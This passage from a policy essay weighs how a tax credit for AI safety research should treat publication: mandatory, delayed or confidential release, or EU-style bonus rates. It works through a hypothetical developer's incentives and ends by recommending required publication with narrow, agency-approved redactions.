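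*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify the titles of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 publications from Google DeepMind. The share about safety had recently risen at OpenAI and, slightly, at Google DeepMind, but had fallen steadily at Anthropic. This doesn't show that Anthropic was doing less safety research, since it may have been publishing more about its products. The paper also reports, based only on the author's acquaintances, that safety researchers at Google DeepMind seem to find it harder to get permission to publish.

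These figures suggest that developers can meet a publication condition for some of their work, but they do not show how much research the condition would make public. Treasury could find out by asking claimants to list their unpublished safety projects from the previous three years.

Many outsiders could use the results. In the conference count for 2026, only 150 of 954 papers had an identifiable link to the safety organisations and funders that the researchers tracked. The method misses some links, but most of the growth seems to come from people outside the established safety groups.

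### Delayed, confidential and better-paid publication

A law could let developers publish later, share their results only with the government, or earn a higher rate for publishing. The European Union already allows higher rates for research subsidies. Under Article 25 of its General Block Exemption Regulation, a government can normally cover up to 50% of a large company's industrial research costs, or 25% of its experimental development costs, without asking the European Commission first. Each limit rises by 15 percentage points if the company spreads its results widely through conferences, publications, open repositories or open-source software.

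The table shows what Matrix could earn on a $10 million project under each approach. The last two rows use the EU's 15-point bonus.

| Rule | Credit if published | Credit if secret | Matrix publishes if secrecy is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication required | $2.5m | $0 | Less than $2.5m |
| Publication required within 12 months | $2.5m | $0 | Less than $2.5m after the first year |
| Confidential copy to an agency | $2.5m | $2.5m | Nothing |
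| 25%, or 40% if published | $4m | $2.5m | Less than $1.5m |
| 10%, or 25% if published | $2.5m | $1m | Less than $1.5m |

Allowing a long delay before publication would remove much of what deters developers from claiming the credit for capabilities research. Suppose a new training method is worth $1 million a month to Matrix until its rivals discover it independently after ten months. Publishing immediately would cost Matrix $10 million, but publishing after a year would cost it nothing. With a credit of $2.5 million, Matrix would come out ahead if it could wait more than seven and a half months. Any delay should therefore be short and apply only to details that other developers need time to protect against.

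Sending a confidential copy to an agency such as CAISI would let the government check the research but wouldn't spread the findings. It also wouldn't discourage developers from claiming the credit for capabilities research, since rivals would never see the results. The agency would have to decide whether the work was safety research, which the AI Futures Project wanted to avoid.

A higher rate for published work would still give some support to safety research that a developer can't release. But the government would also be paying for secret work, which outsiders can't check for mislabelling. The EU offers the same 15-point bonus to companies that license protected results to anyone at a market price. Licensing would let Matrix recover some of the cost of a new defence while other developers used it. But Matrix could also collect the credit on a capabilities advance and sell licences to its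 rivals, so a safety credit shouldn't treat licensing as a substitute for publication.

The EU's rules may change on January 1, 2027, when the European Commission planned for a revised regulation to take effect. In late November, Legal 500's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) still described the regulation as forthcoming. A drafter who wants to copy the bonus should check whether the final version keeps it.

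Requiring publication, with narrow exceptions, is better than paying a bonus for it. Matrix could have 90 days to publish after finishing a project, or longer if other developers needed time to fix a weakness. If some details were too dangerous to release, it could publish a summary and give CAISI the complete results. CAISI should have to approve each redaction, and commercial value shouldn't be enough to justify one, except for the architecture and production code of an unreleased model.
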